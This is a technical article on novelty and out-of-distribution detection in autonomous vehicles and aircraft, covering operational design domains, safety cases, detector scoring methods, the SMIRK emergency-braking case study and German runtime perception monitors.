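# Novelty detection in deployed autonomous systems: finding unseen situations, tracing their source and revising training, operating limits and safety cases

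## What counts as a new situation

An autonomous system is a machine whose software takes actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless taxis, drones, warehouse robots, spacecraft and some aircraft functions. Much of their software is built with machine learning, in which engineers fit a mathematical model to a large collection of examples instead of writing out rules for the machine's behaviour. Because the collection is finite, the machine will eventually encounter a sign, a vehicle or a kind of weather that its developers never recorded or tested. Novelty detection covers the methods for noticing such situations, on board as they happen or afterwards from recordings. A novelty detector is any component or process that flags them.

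A situation is novel only relative to a reference, which may be the model's training data, the scenarios in which engineers verified it, or the written conditions in which its developer intends it to work. These references only partly overlap, so the same street can be new relative to one but not another.

### Training, verification and release

Most of the public evidence concerns automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver's continuous control. Developers of an ADS start by writing down its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, including roads, speeds, weather, hours and city. Aviation engineers have adopted the concept from the car industry. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, divide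 the ODD's parameters into environmental ones such as air temperature, operational ones such as altitude and speed, and those that describe the system's own health. System health is easy to overlook, but a robotaxi with a dead sensor may be outside its ODD on a street where it drove without trouble the day before.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers develop and release learned components, such as pedestrian detectors. They work out how each component could contribute to an accident and derive safety requirements from that. They collect separate datasets for training and checking, then train many candidate models, adjusting the settings between attempts. Independent testers then probe the chosen model at the limits of its performance. If it fails, the team gathers more data or redefines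 the requirements. On release, the model goes into the vehicle with monitors that check whether the design assumptions still hold.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company builds its system. A simulator generates traffic, a second model called the Critic grades the driving, and the driving model learns by trial and error from the resulting rewards and penalties. A separate onboard layer checks each path the driving model proposes before the car follows it.

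The most common basis for deciding whether to release a system is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated ODD. The argument starts with a main claim, for instance that a car obeys the traffic signs in its area reliably enough to carry passengers. It then breaks this claim into parts that engineers can check, in this case that the camera captures the sign, the model classifies it and the planning software slows the car. Test results, simulation runs and records of data collection are the evidence for each part. The argument also depends on assumptions, such as that the test images resemble the signs on the streets. A new situation can make an assumption false, and the test results, though still a correct record of the tests, then no longer support the claim. Hodge and colleagues therefore treat the safety case as something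 that an operator must maintain for as long as the system is in use.

### The model's coverage and its gaps

Hodge and colleagues represent the world, the ODD and the model as nested regions. W is everything the system could experience. C, a part of W, is the ODD. M is the part of C that the trained model covers. Since a model only approximates its ODD, some of C lies outside M. M also contains holes, labelled B, where the model makes errors although it appears to cover those situations.

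Their worked example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C, because nobody designed the car for Chinese roads. A rare European sign lies inside C, because the car is allowed to drive where it appears, but outside M, because too few training images show it for the model to learn it. The gap B appears when the developers choose the training settings with the best overall score and the resulting model fails to learn a particular sign that was in the data.

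The three failures look the same to a passenger, because the car misses a sign each time, but they need different remedies. For the foreign sign, the developer has to keep the car off those roads or widen the ODD and do the work that requires. More images should help with the rare sign, but they may do little for the sign that the model failed to learn from adequate data, because that fault lies in the training. The review is inconsistent about the cause of B. The diagram's caption gives it as insufficient or erroneous learning, while a later passage adds insufficient and erroneous data. A thin dataset and a poor training run are probably hard to distinguish in practice too, and telling them apart takes an investigation. The search for causes after Cruise's 2023 pedestrian collision is a later example.

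In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely under the distribution from which the training data came. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) groups OOD detection with novelty detection, anomaly detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition, all of which define some familiar distribution and look for departures from it. OOD is easy to confuse with ODD, the operational design domain, but an input can be OOD and still fall inside the ODD, as the rare European sign does.

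M can also be larger than C, although the diagram places it wholly inside C. Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's region to be larger than the domain of the whole system, as a margin for robustness. The combinations below add the verified scenarios as a further reference, using an imaginary robotaxi whose ODD is one European city in daylight and without snow.

| Situation | In the training data? | In the verified scenarios? | In the ODD? | Consequence |
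|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare local sign, few images, no test | Barely | No | Yes | The car may drive there without evidence that it can |
| Pedestrian carrying a ladder, staged only in tests | No | Yes | Yes | Tests show whether the model copes with something it never learned from |
| Temporary sign with many images but no test | Yes | No | Yes | The car may cope, but nobody has checked |
| Night street, from recordings added for robustness | Yes | No | No | The model may work; the safety case does not cover it |
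| Snow, tested only to confirm that the car stops | No | Yes | No | Engineers have verified the stop and not the driving |
| Chinese sign | No | No | No | New by every reference |

A rare local sign is harder to handle, because no written limit keeps the car away from it. One solution is to find where the model's coverage ends and use something else beyond that point. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes a tool that shows air traffic controllers how much distance to leave between landing aircraft. The developers could not prove from the available data that the learned models were safe for every combination of wind, runway, aircraft type and airline, so they measure error rates for each subset on data kept apart from training. If the error rate and the upper bound of its confidence interval are both within the target, allowing for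 a small tolerance, the subset counts as covered and the software uses the learned models. Otherwise it switches to conservative models that do not use machine learning.

That works only if the developers have thought of the relevant variable. Kaakai and colleagues reserve the word "novelty" for cases where the developers missed one, so that data fall inside the ODD as written but a better description, with at least one more parameter, would have excluded them. Their example is a takeoff function whose ODD specifies only altitude and Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. In warmer air, the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, so the model receives a pair of values that looks ordinary but is wrong for the conditions. At 14,000 feet, the model then gives a point at Mach 0.3 the response appropriate to Mach 0.225.

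An on-board monitor may well miss this. According to the paper, if engineers could detect the difference in flight, they would already have made the feature a parameter of the ODD. A simple check on outputs can still catch a wrong response so large that it leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, engineers discover the difference through testing, a review of the ODD or data gathered in service, and they usually redefine the ODD by adding a parameter or changing a range. In a simpler case from the same paper, the range changes because the ODD stops at Mach 0.4 and heavier cargo aircraft turn out to exceed that speed on takeoff.

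### Changed appearance and new meaning

In a covariate shift, inputs differ from the training data in appearance but not in meaning. The distribution p(x) of inputs x changes, while the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct label y stays the same. In a semantic shift, inputs have a meaning for which the model has no label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a system's first encounter with a bicycle as an example of semantic shift. Its example of covariate shift is a system encountering familiar categories at night, which may degrade its performance.

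Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) observe in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that an unknown object usually occupies a patch of an otherwise normal image, whereas fog or darkness alters the whole image. A detector that scores the image as a whole could therefore miss the object, and one that searches for strange patches could miss the fog. They propose separate branches for the two cases.

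Hodge and colleagues also classify concept shift as semantic shift. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but the correct labels change. For example, a new traffic law could require different driving at a lane marking that looks the same as before. A detector that examines only the inputs will not flag this change.

The distinction affects which response is appropriate. Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to treat a blurred sign differently from a sign of a kind it has never seen. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists cleaning up the input, discarding it and retraining the model as responses that suit different shifts, even shifts of the same type.

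Whether something counts as a shift depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues note that an earlier catalogue of unusual driving situations lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, while the BMW and Daimler systems that let the driver hand over control operate only in traffic jams. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, a case stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training set. This definition is consistent, but it leaves out danger. A child who may run out from behind a parked car is a risk even if the data contains many such cases.

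### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise when nothing in the system has broken. The older ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed electronic part. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the sources of SOTIF hazards as incomplete requirements and technical limitations, either of which can stay harmless until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, makes it dangerous.

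The standard sorts scenarios into four classes by whether engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The class of unknown but safe scenarios is large and easily overlooked. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but a neural network will often produce a high uncertainty estimate there. For safety purposes, a detector that flags every unfamiliar ceiling produces false alarms, even if each flag is statistically correct.

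These classes match the earlier vocabulary only loosely, because "known" refers to what the engineers know. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown unsafe class, and inputs outside the ODD as an example of the known unsafe one. These are fine as examples, but engineers can be aware of a gap in the training data, as the developers of the air traffic tool were. They can also be unaware that their model never learned a particular sign, even though it had plenty of images of it.

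Engineers can assess known scenarios one at a time. For unknown scenarios, the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes statistical testing as the way to get it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that testing before release may fall short because triggering events may have a heavy tail, meaning that there are many kinds of event that are each very rare but are not rare as a group.

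Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of hazardous event and each kind occurs once in 100 million miles. A fleet then meets a hazardous event about every 10,000 miles. A test programme of a million miles would encounter roughly 100 events, nearly all of different kinds. If the engineers fixed every one, they would remove about 1 percent of the hazard.

The standard therefore also requires field monitoring, in which the operator continually reviews logs, reports and citations from vehicles on the road. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, and a successful fix then moves it from unsafe to safe. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of progress, however, because one common hazard can pose more risk than a hundred rare ones.

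### From a flag to a new release

Acting on a discovery involves seven steps. Real organisations skip some of them or merge them.

1. Someone or something flags the case. It may be a novelty detector on board, software that searches recordings, or a member of the public who complains. Waymo has its Critic look for poor driving in the company's logs. This can catch failures in situations that look ordinary, but a strange situation that the car happened to handle well may go unflagged.

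2. The vehicle responds, if the flag came in time. It can slow down, change route, ask a person for help or seek a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot safely continue. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear: a model that interprets the scene can prompt the car to turn around. The response also has to work when an unforeseen event forces the car out of its ODD at short notice.

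3. The vehicle saves a recording. A rule that makes it do so is a trigger, and events that match no trigger may leave little to study.

4. Engineers carry out a source analysis, the investigation of why the system was unprepared. The regions of the York diagram offer a first sorting: outside the ODD, too little data, or data that the model failed to learn.

5. They change something. It may be the training data, the software, the ODD or the safety case, and often several together. Synthetic examples can fill a gap in the data, but Hodge and colleagues warn that a generator built on the existing dataset can reproduce the biases that caused the gap. Waymo's published account goes from the flagged event directly to generating better behaviour as training material, with no separate step for revising the ODD.

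6. They verify the changed system. Waymo (2026) considers it impossible to find every rare case on the road, and relies on simulation in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what the car does.

7. The operator redeploys, after a fresh decision that the risk is acceptable. Retraining has by then altered what counts as familiar, so the novelty detector may need retraining as well. Otherwise it will go on comparing the road with a dataset that the driving model has outgrown.

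## An emergency braking system with a novelty detector in its safety case

Developers rarely publish a complete safety case, so outsiders seldom see what a novelty detector contributes to one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, forbids its use in real vehicles. It is a driver-assistance system rather than an ADS, because a person drives and the software only brakes in an emergency.

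### From radar to brakes

Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain (ODD) small so that they could finish the safety case, which still runs to 34 documents, datasets and test reports. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian may be an adult in casual or business clothes, a boy or a male road worker.

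A radar tracks objects ahead, and the software estimates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. If the estimate is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network called YOLOv5s that draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. If the detector finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the combined confidence passes a threshold, the car brakes at full force.

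The anomaly detector therefore runs only after YOLOv5s has detected a pedestrian. It can cancel braking but not start it, and it never processes a pedestrian so unusual that YOLOv5s misses them.

This design follows from the safety requirements. The top-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To brake when it should, the software must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision falls below four seconds. To avoid braking when it shouldn't, it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The safety case relies on the anomaly detector to meet this last requirement.

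Under the safety case, SMIRK withholds emergency braking when its anomaly detector rejects an input, leaving the driver in control. A false alarm from the detector therefore leaves a real pedestrian without the protection of emergency braking. After rejecting an object once, SMIRK treats it as anomalous in every later frame, so a clearer later image does not restore the braking.

Borg and colleagues accept this trade-off because the car has a driver. They rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but also as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. What they call ghost braking, when the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The same trade-off would be much harder to defend in a driverless car.

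### How detectors score an input

SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that engineers train together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. In SMIRK the list has 1,024 entries, about 3 percent of the size of the input. Training makes the pair good at rebuilding images like those in the training set, and the method relies on its being worse at others. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, here the mean squared difference between the n original values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x′ᵢ:

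R(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects an image if R exceeds 0.004. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of about 6 percent of the full range. Borg and colleagues set the threshold so that SMIRK rejected roughly as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it hardly separated a pedestrian from a simple geometric shape, because the background dominated the error. The team had more success with the contents of the pedestrian detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. Schmidt and colleagues' proposal to use separate branches for strange objects and strange scenes addresses the same difficulty. The autoencoder remained unreliable at distances below 10 metres, which the team attributes to a shortage of close-up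 training images, and SMIRK does not use it there.

Many other detectors need no second network, because they compute a score from a classifier that is already running. For each class k the classifier produces a raw number zₖ, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive values that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest detector flags an input if the largest of these values, the maximum softmax probability, is low. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the baseline method, based on the observation that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower values. It works on a finished model without retraining. Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the same maximum, 0.98, as logits of 15, 11 and 10. Classifiers are also often confident and wrong on OOD inputs,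 as *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out.

The energy score retains the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Inputs with higher energy count as more novel. The two inputs above have energies of about −5 and −15, so a threshold of −10 would flag the first and pass the second, although their softmax values are identical.

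Two further methods measure distance. They compare features, the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes from an image, because distances between raw images are hard to model. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers average the feature vectors of each class in the training data to get a centre μₖ. They also estimate a covariance matrix C, which describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The score of an input with feature vector f is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

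M(x) = minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ discounts deviations in directions where the training data also vary. If the features are independent, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 4. The method works best if each class forms a single compact cloud of points. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid that assumption and use the distance to the m-th closest feature vector in the training data:

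D(x) = ‖f − f₍ₘ₎‖

Using the m-th nearest neighbour rather than the closest prevents a few stray training images from making a strange input look familiar. The drawback is that the vehicle has to store and search a large collection of feature vectors.

None of these scores indicates by itself how often a given threshold will raise a false alarm. Conformal calibration supplies that. Engineers set aside n familiar examples that they did not use for training and compute their scores. A new input with score s, where higher means more novel, then receives a p-value:

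p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the false alarm rate the engineers will accept. With 999 calibration examples and α at 1 percent, it flags an input if no more than nine of them score at least as high. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it will be among the ten highest at most 1 percent of the time. This holds for any score, even a crude one.

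For the same reason, calibration does not guarantee any detection rate. Random scores would have a perfectly controlled false alarm rate but would be useless. The guarantee is also an average over all familiar inputs, so the false alarm rate can be 1 percent overall but much higher for one kind of pedestrian. It also requires that the new input and the calibration examples be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Video frames from a single trip do not meet this requirement. As Sinha and colleagues explain, engineers train a model on a shuffled mixture of weather from many trips, but a vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather on each trip. If rain raises the score, most of the false alarms will occur on wet days.

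### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues generated their images with eight human figures and five geometric shapes, and used each in only one dataset. The development data contain a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual and a cylinder. The internal test data contain two other adults, a sphere and a cone. The verification data contain a woman in business clothes, a boy, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers who had no part in developing the model ran the tests on these verification data.

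| Images within 80 metres | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, pedestrian detector alone | 444 | 330 |
| False positives with the anomaly detector | 13 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians, pedestrian detector alone | 173 | 210 |
| Missed pedestrians with the anomaly detector | 193 | 2,972 |

The requirements allow at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images. The pedestrian detector alone produced 0.42 in the internal test and 0.21 in verification, so SMIRK would have failed this requirement without the anomaly detector. The anomaly detector rejected every geometric shape and reduced the rates to 0.012 and 0.015.

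In verification, however, the anomaly detector also cancelled 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres of the car. The paper's breakdown by pedestrian type shows that 2,546 of these, or 92 percent, were of adult men, and the only adult man in the verification data is the construction worker. The detector cancelled 3.8 percent of the correct detections of him, against 0.3 percent for the boy and 0.02 percent for the woman. His clothes are the likely reason, since nobody in the training data is a road worker, although the boy was also new and was affected much less.

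SMIRK's ODD includes road workers, so the detector's flags on the construction worker were false alarms relative to the ODD, although they were correct relative to the training data. In the internal test, the anomaly detector cancelled about 0.02 percent of correct detections within 80 metres, compared with 1.8 percent in verification. Engineers who had calibrated it on the internal test would have expected a false alarm rate about 90 times too low.

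Borg and colleagues still conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. For example, it misses 3.2 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the limit is 7 percent. The result for five-frame sequences is less clear. The written requirement allows at most 1 percent of them to contain more than one miss, but the limit in the tables of results is 3 percent. With the anomaly detector, 2.3 percent of the verification sequences fail, which meets the limit in the tables but not the one in the requirement. Without the detector, only 0.13 percent fail.

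The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first possible frame every time and avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres away. In 13 further drives towards a shape, SMIRK never braked. All the drives passed again when the team varied the settings at random by up to 10 percent. Only eight of these drives involved the construction worker. If SMIRK failed to brake for him 3.8 percent of the time, all eight would still pass about three times in four.

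Because a rejected object stays rejected, the first image after the four-second limit is especially important. A car travelling at 70 km/h reaches that limit 78 metres from a person standing in the road, and the anomaly detector rejected no correct detections at that distance. If the car is slower or the pedestrian steps out late, the first image may be taken 10 to 50 metres away, where all the wrongful rejections occurred.

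The perfect record on shapes also deserves some caution. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their negative examples have little variety, because the simulator contains only scripted objects. A plain cube is a poor substitute for a deer or a road sign. They also gave every shape the same simplified radar signature, and say that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the drives.

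### Rare novelties among many frames

SMIRK's verification data contain 3 percent non-pedestrian images. The images a detector should flag may be far rarer on real roads, so a smaller share of its alarms would be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera takes 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. A detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would then raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour. If one real novelty appears in every 100 hours of driving and stays in view for two seconds, it fills 60 frames, and a detector with a 95 percent detection rate flags 57 of them. Over the same 100 hours, it also flags about 108,000 ordinary frames, so only about one flag in 1,900 is real.

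A better detection rate would hardly help, since at most three more novel frames remain to be found. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one frame in 190,000 for half the flags to be correct.

Another solution is to run the novelty detector less often. SMIRK runs it only on frames that pass both the radar and pedestrian detector checks. If one frame in 1,000 passed both checks, and all the novel frames were among them, the same 100 hours would produce 108 false alarms and 57 real flags. But the novelty detector then cannot find anything the earlier checks missed.

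Engineers can also have the system raise an alarm only after it flags several frames in a row. If the false alarms were independent of one another, three would coincide by chance in only one in a million sets of three consecutive frames, or about 11 times in 100 hours. The real novelty would almost certainly still produce three flags in a row, but waiting for them would delay the alarm by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about two metres.

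But false alarms are rarely independent, because whatever causes one usually stays in view. Suppose instead that the false flags come from puddles or odd shop fronts that each trigger the detector for two seconds. The 108,000 false flags then form 1,800 separate events for one real event, a ratio barely better than before. A three-frame rule would remove none of these false events, while a three-second rule would remove them all but also miss the real novelty, which lasts only two seconds.

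Grouping therefore helps when scores flicker but helps little when familiar things consistently look strange. Sinha and colleagues ask how a robot could distinguish sporadic errors, which may be tolerable, from the consistent errors a changed environment produces, and how many consecutive missed detections would cause a failure. They say that detecting such shifts reliably during operation, without assuming that inputs are independent, is largely an open problem. SMIRK does the reverse of grouping and permanently rejects an object after a single flag.

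### Before release, between releases and on the road

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the flag triggers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (Henriksson et al., 2023) proposes using novelty detection as a release criterion, to choose and expand the ODD, and as a run-time measure.

Developers could use the frequency of novel inputs as one criterion for deciding whether the software is ready for release. Suppose a detector with the false alarm and detection rates used above flags 3 percent of frames during test drives in the intended ODD. The share of frames that are novel is then about (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 2.1 percent, and the training data probably lack something common. The criterion would not reveal the two-second novelty, which raises the share of flagged frames from 1 percent to 1.0005 percent. Developers could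 also track the frequency after release as a safety performance indicator tied to a claim in the safety case. A low figure is reassuring only if they have measured the detection rate separately, since a detector that never flags anything would also produce a low figure.

For ODD selection and expansion, Henriksson and colleagues suggest feeding the novel samples back into training and development. SMIRK's construction worker would be an obvious candidate. In this use, a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time but puts nobody at risk, and engineers can review the highest-scoring samples first and stop when their budget runs out. Sinha and colleagues add a reason not to wait for accidents: in a reliable robot, failures of the whole system are extremely rare even though its learned components often make errors. Engineers cannot keep or label everything a fleet records, so they need some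 method of selecting data.

Henriksson and colleagues propose a minimal risk condition as a possible response to a sequence of novel samples at run time. SMIRK instead leaves the car moving and the driver in charge. A minimal risk condition suits a driverless vehicle better, but it also makes false alarms conspicuous. In the example above, with 1,800 false events in 100 hours, a car that stopped for each one would stop about every three minutes. Stopping can itself be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must not land on a busy road because its vision has become unreliable.

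### Unusual appearance and actual error

Researchers usually compare detectors by how well they find things that are absent from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests this on five established driving benchmarks. Three contain mainly objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and two contain mainly small obstacles such as boxes and debris. The detector scores every pixel, and there are two main measures. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, how many of the flagged pixels are truly novel. The other measure is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of the novel pixels.

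Alarms on the road are hard to predict from such results. In an image of the size that SMIRK uses, a 1 percent false positive rate means about 3,600 wrongly flagged pixels. The car may brake if they form a single patch, whereas a filter could remove them if they are scattered. Average precision also depends on how common novel pixels are in the test images, which researchers choose because they contain something unusual. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticises earlier work on driving for testing a narrow selection of detectors, for instance only those based on reconstruction, under few kinds of unfamiliar conditions. Rankings from that work are therefore a weak guide to which of the scores above would work best in a car.

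Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection to such comparisons in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a monitor should discard wrong predictions, and that novelty is the wrong thing to test it on. In their experiments, comparing monitors by their ability to find OOD inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors. They call their alternative out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines it for a classifier whose answer is f(x) when the correct answer is Ω(x). The monitor should accept x if f(x) = Ω(x) and reject it otherwise, whether or not x is familiar. Even the training data usually contain inputs that the monitor should reject, since classifiers rarely get all their training examples right.

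SMIRK's results support the objection, but they also show that a model's errors are an imperfect standard.

| Input to SMIRK | Unlike the training data? | Is the model wrong? | Should the car brake, if a collision is imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid that the model takes for a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Construction worker whom the model finds correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distant boy whom the model finds, with a badly fitting box | Yes | Yes, by the scoring rule | Yes |
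| Pedestrian at the edge of the picture whom the model misses | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

The construction worker is the case Guérin and colleagues describe, an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly. The distant boy is a problem for their own standard. SMIRK's scoring rule counts a detection as false if the predicted and true boxes overlap on less than half of the total area they cover. Most of the false positives that remained in verification are boys at long range who fill only a few pixels. Borg and colleagues observe that braking would be right in these cases, even though the rule counts the detections as wrong.

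Sinha and colleagues define the problem by its effect on the whole system. They distinguish a change in the distribution of inputs from what they call functional uncertainty, which concerns when and where a particular model's predictions can be trusted. Whether a wrong prediction matters depends on the task and the moment. A delivery drone that overlooks an unfamiliar species of bird far away is unlikely to hit it, but overlooking a nearby tree could make the drone crash. The researchers want monitors to predict such failures, with help from sensors that the model does not use.

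This answers the objection in principle, since an unfamiliar appearance that does no harm would no longer count, but it does not supply a detector. A monitor on the road has access to neither the correct answer nor the outcome, and has to infer both from things it can measure, including appearance. Appearance can still help. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) took three networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same dataset, and tested them on four driving datasets. Discarding the pixels with suspicious scores greatly reduced the risk of wrong labels, even on datasets the networks had not been trained on, though it left part of the image without a label. It is probably sensible to keep novelty scores as one input and judge the monitor by the accidents it prevents and causes. For SMIRK, that would mean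 counting the construction worker's lost detections as well as the ghost braking that the detector avoided.

Research on camera-based aircraft landing has taken up the distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors, but notes that many existing detectors are still useful if engineers evaluate them on how well they anticipate errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the network's internal features. Engineers first identify which features the last stage of the network relies on for its numerical estimate. If an image does not activate them, the system discards the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the output seems confident. This paper also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but its test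 differs from the one Guérin and colleagues proposed, because a prediction can be wrong even when all the expected features are present.

Taha and colleagues come closest to building the system-level view into a detector. They train a network to label objects of any kind as harmful or harmless. In the training labels, an object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside a danger zone in front of the car. The zone turns with the steering, and its depth in metres is a minimum safe distance plus twice the car's speed in metres per second. At 70 km/h, it reaches about 39 metres beyond the minimum distance. They report that, in simulation, the network found kinds of objects absent from its training data and classified them by the threat they posed. They present the zone as a simplified first step. It ignores the object's own movement, so a child running towards the road counts as harmless until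 they enter the zone.

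## Two research monitors, one based on training data and one on a written catalogue

SMIRK uses its anomaly detector's flags only to cancel braking. Two German research groups have built monitors whose flags also start a recording, so that engineers can study the scene and extend the system. The monitor from Clausthal University of Technology compares what the car encounters with the data used to train its perception models. The one from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) compares it with a catalogue of traffic situations that experts have written as logical formulas.

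### Disagreement between camera and lidar

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a car with two perception systems. The main one combines several neural networks that use different sensors. The fallback uses no machine learning. It groups the points detected by a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and classifies each group by fixed rules about size and shape. A rectangular group counts as a vehicle and a cylindrical one as a pedestrian. Two monitors check the neural networks. Their flags go to a remote control centre, where an operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop or drive the car remotely.

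The Function Monitor checks whether the networks agree. It first computes a Safe Zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions, and ignores every object outside it. Sensors differ in range and field of view, so comparing every detected object would produce frequent mismatches, many over objects that pose no immediate danger. For each object inside the zone, the monitor compares the class, distance and size that the networks report. If a difference exceeds the limit derived from a hazard analysis, the monitor raises a flag and starts a recording, and a voting component excludes the deviating network's output.

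The team tested this in a parking lot on a Volkswagen ID.3 with one camera network and one lidar network. They attached a poster of a car to a box and put the box in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network found only sparse points and no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor flagged the contradiction and the car made an emergency stop.

A detector that compares camera images with training data could easily have accepted the poster as familiar, since a picture of a car looks much like the cars in any driving dataset. Disagreement between networks is therefore a useful warning sign even without a record of familiar situations, as long as the networks make different mistakes.

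However, disagreement between two networks does not show which one is wrong. The design relies on a majority vote, which two disagreeing networks cannot produce. A third network would break the tie, but not always correctly. If two networks miss an unfamiliar obstacle and the third detects it, the third is outvoted. Engineers would still get the recording, but the car would also need to stop, because the combined output would omit the obstacle.

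If every network misses the obstacle, the monitor raises no flag. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) describe the comparison procedure for an earlier version in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. This procedure counts two empty object lists as consistent. They tested it on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car facing a wooden dummy that only one of the two sensors detected. The monitor reported an inconsistency when the dummy was inside the zone. When the dummy was outside, the filter emptied both lists, so the monitor reported agreement. It would also have reported agreement if both networks had missed a dummy inside the zone. Networks are more likely to miss the same object if they are similar, and in this version both used the same detector design and took their distances from the same lidar camera.

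### The methods behind the Anomaly Monitor

The Clausthal group's Anomaly Monitor is meant to address shared misses. It checks directly whether the sensor data resemble the training data. If they do not, the networks may be unreliable, so the system is designed to switch the car to the rule-based fallback. In the ID.3 tests, the monitor examined only the camera image. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes an earlier version of the system that had no such monitor.

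For the ID.3, Aslam and colleagues name autoencoders, which SMIRK also uses, and a related method called GANomaly. GANomaly compresses an image, rebuilds it, compresses the rebuilt version and scores the difference between the two compressed forms. During training, another network is trained to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which makes the rebuilt images more realistic. Because the training images show only familiar things, the rebuilt image should lack any unfamiliar object, and the two compressed forms should then differ.

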